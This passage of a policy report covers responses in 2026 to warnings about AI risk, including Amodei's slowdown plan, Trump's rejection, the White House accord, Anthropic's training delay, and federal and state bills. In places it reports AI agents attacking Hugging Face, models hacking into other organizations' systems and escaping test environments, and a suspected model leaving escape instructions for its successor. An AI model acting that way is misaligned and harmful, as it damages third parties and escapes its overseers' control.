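*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that statements by the heads of the companies then increased it further. On September 11, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thought development needed to slow down. July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which he had signed, had not gone as far as asking for a slowdown.

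### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the next day and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

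He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when Hogarth signed the letter asking for one. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way, so researchers could have learned little from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is good on research but weaker on politics, because governments take years to write rules and train inspectors, and they could have used a pause in 2023 to do that work.

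His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains its models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The other two steps depend on the evaluators because developers can't see what their rivals are training, and a developer that promises to slow down has a strong reason to cheat if it thinks the others are cheating. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to using evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

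Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because cartels raise prices that way. A court could see an agreement to train weaker models as much the same thing.

### Trump's rejection

Trump answered on September 14 in three posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the warnings part of "a sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

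He gave two reasons besides the insults. One was that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies". It does have some powers over them. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. But the commission was investigating incidents that had already happened. It can punish a company after a server is hacked, but punishment afterward would be no use against the kind of disaster that Hubinger fears.

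The other reason was the race with China. Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading everyone "by a lot". The second claim weakens the first as an argument against slowing down, because a country with a large lead could slow down to work on safety and still be ahead. Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, so he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while American companies slow down.

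### The White House accord

Two weeks later Trump brought the companies together. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

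1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, including whether they hack into systems they were not supposed to touch.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, whereas the law requires public companies to have their accounts checked in a similar way and punishes false audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump.

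Self-policing was introduced on the same day as a damaging report about OpenAI. While Altman was on stage presenting new products, Basu noted, *The New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first of its models broke into other organizations' computers. If so, OpenAI's problem was that its leaders did not act on what their staff told them. A board committee might help, provided its members are willing to overrule the executives.

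The accord is the closest the White House has come to doing what those issuing the warnings asked. But another obvious cause was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The line about hacking reads like a response to those disclosures, and Basu describes the whole pact as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The signatories also left Congress the option of making the measures law later.

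### Bessent's reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the executives more calmly. In an interview that Axios published on October 3, he said that "alarmism without solutions" was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He thought the people in the laboratories had to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

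The charge about solutions is unfair to Amodei, who had published a three-step plan three weeks earlier. The reply about slowing down is harder to dismiss. On August 28, about two weeks before Altman backed a slowdown, OpenAI had started training a model much more powerful than any it had released. A company that believes its own warnings could at least have waited. But a company that waits alone mostly just loses customers to its competitors, which is why Amodei had asked for the government's help.

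Bessent also made a better case about China than Trump had. He said Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but came without guardrails. If that is right, an American slowdown of any length could leave the least careful developers with the most dangerous models. That risk is also a strong reason to talk to China, which the administration was partly doing. Bessent had discussed rogue agents and biological attacks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China of serious AI incidents. But Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

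### Wang's warning and Anthropic's delay

On Sunday, November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the warnings. An Anthropic employee had just posted a proof, worked out with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Wang thought humanity's reaction over the next year would matter enormously. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating that outcome as inevitable.

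In August Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's employer, had said he was surprised that AI developers talked so much about doom. He worried more about a few people controlling superintelligence, and argued that the way to a good future was to give it to everyone. But the two men agree on how laboratories should use their computing power. Wang said that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's own, to use the vast majority of it to serve customers and not to pursue recursive self-improvement. That would be a kind of slowdown, though neither man named a limit that anyone could enforce.

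On November 30, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will not widely release new frontier models until its filters against misuse are better. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

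He still thinks that stopping AI altogether is neither possible nor desirable. He also objects to treating the danger as having fixed odds, as the 10% that Paul Tudor Jones heard from four developers might suggest. In his view, the odds depend on how carefully companies train their models and whether anyone makes them hold back a bad one. He proposed that Congress pass a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI development as a whole.

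Anthropic gives something up by delaying, which its leaders' earlier warnings mostly had not required, but the delay will not give the world much more time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and the delay does not bind its competitors. At two and a half days each, it would take about 146 such delays to gain the extra year that Amodei wanted in September. A delay that every leading company observed would gain far more time, so the estimate supports both Bessent's demand that companies act and Amodei's claim that they can't do enough alone.

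### Bills and laws

Members of Congress have written several bills that would require some of this, but none was law by December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three most important, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

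| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposed in Congress | The shared powers above, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability when models harm third parties in ways nobody intended; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
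| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Proposed in Congress | A way to suspend or shut down AI systems in an emergency |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, reports of incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
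| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

The MONITOR Act has the strictest rules on releases, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test inside OpenAI. A regulator that examines a model only when the company wants to sell it would have been too late. The SAFE AI Act handles this better because government evaluators would already be on site. It is also the closest to Amodei's proposal and to Greg Jensen's idea of making developers liable for crimes that their programs commit.

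Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028, the year Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence. Trump has rejected new federal rules and can veto any of these bills until January 2029. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

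States have passed weaker laws. New York's applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its October rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. A fine that size will not deter a large developer, but a public finding that it had hidden an incident might, especially if its shareholders then sued.

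Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits matter because a published safety plan describes only what a company intends to do. None of the three state laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since proposed more state oversight, including a framework for shutting down rogue AI agents.

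### Questions for the companies

Hogarth wanted legislators to question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. Altman testified under oath to a Senate panel in May 2023, a month after Hogarth's essay, and Amodei followed in July. Neither hearing was the thorough cross-examination by independent experts that Hogarth wanted.

House Democrats tried again after the July attack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that they sent OpenAI 23 written questions in August 2026 and asked for answers within two weeks. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so they should be able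 to call the hearing themselves from January.

Congress has put more pressure on Nvidia over a different matter. On November 12, the chairmen of three House committees sent Nvidia a second request, asking that its general counsel, a Commerce Department official and Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee wanted Huang and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify publicly, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). Huang testified to senators on December 3 and said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

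Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that lawmakers were also seeking new limits on chip exports. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, six months before Hogarth's essay, so his warning did not cause the policy. Hogarth asked governments to control who could use the most advanced hardware, including companies at home. Export limits do only part of this, because they slow down China but leave American developers free to buy as many chips as they can afford.

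### Agreements between countries

Other international efforts are at an early stage. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that the call had no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to create a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

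The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which places extra duties on the makers of the largest models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before any of the investors in this report issued their warnings.

### What the warners asked for and what they got

Warnings have had the clearest effect when the person giving them could also act on them. Amodei called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators. He then delayed training at his company, Anthropic, and by November outside evaluators were working inside it. Ministers gave Hogarth a post that let him pursue some of what he had asked for.

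The warnings are less clearly linked to laws. Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry, so the warnings are plainly part of the argument for the bills. But so are the July incidents, and a lawmaker who cites both can't easily say which one mattered. The effect of Jensen's interview is the hardest to judge, because he gave it on September 11, between Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

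| Request | Who made it | Status in December 2026 | Did the warning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony under oath | Hogarth; House Democrats | Altman and Amodei testified in 2023; no new House hearing with AI chiefs yet | Not shown; the 2023 hearings only came after Hogarth's essay |
| Disclosure of safety findings | Hogarth | California requires some, and New York will from January; no federal law | Not shown, though Anthropic supported California's law |
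| Control of advanced chips | Hogarth; Amodei, for exports | The US restricts exports to China but not use at home | No; the restrictions came first |
| A joint laboratory | Hogarth | Not in the White House accord, the three main bills or Burnham's proposal | Nothing to explain |
| A slowdown | Signatories of the 2023 letter; Jensen; Amodei | Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks; Trump opposes new federal rules | Yes for Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced himself |
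| Liability for what AI programs do | Jensen | In the draft SAFE AI Act | Not shown |
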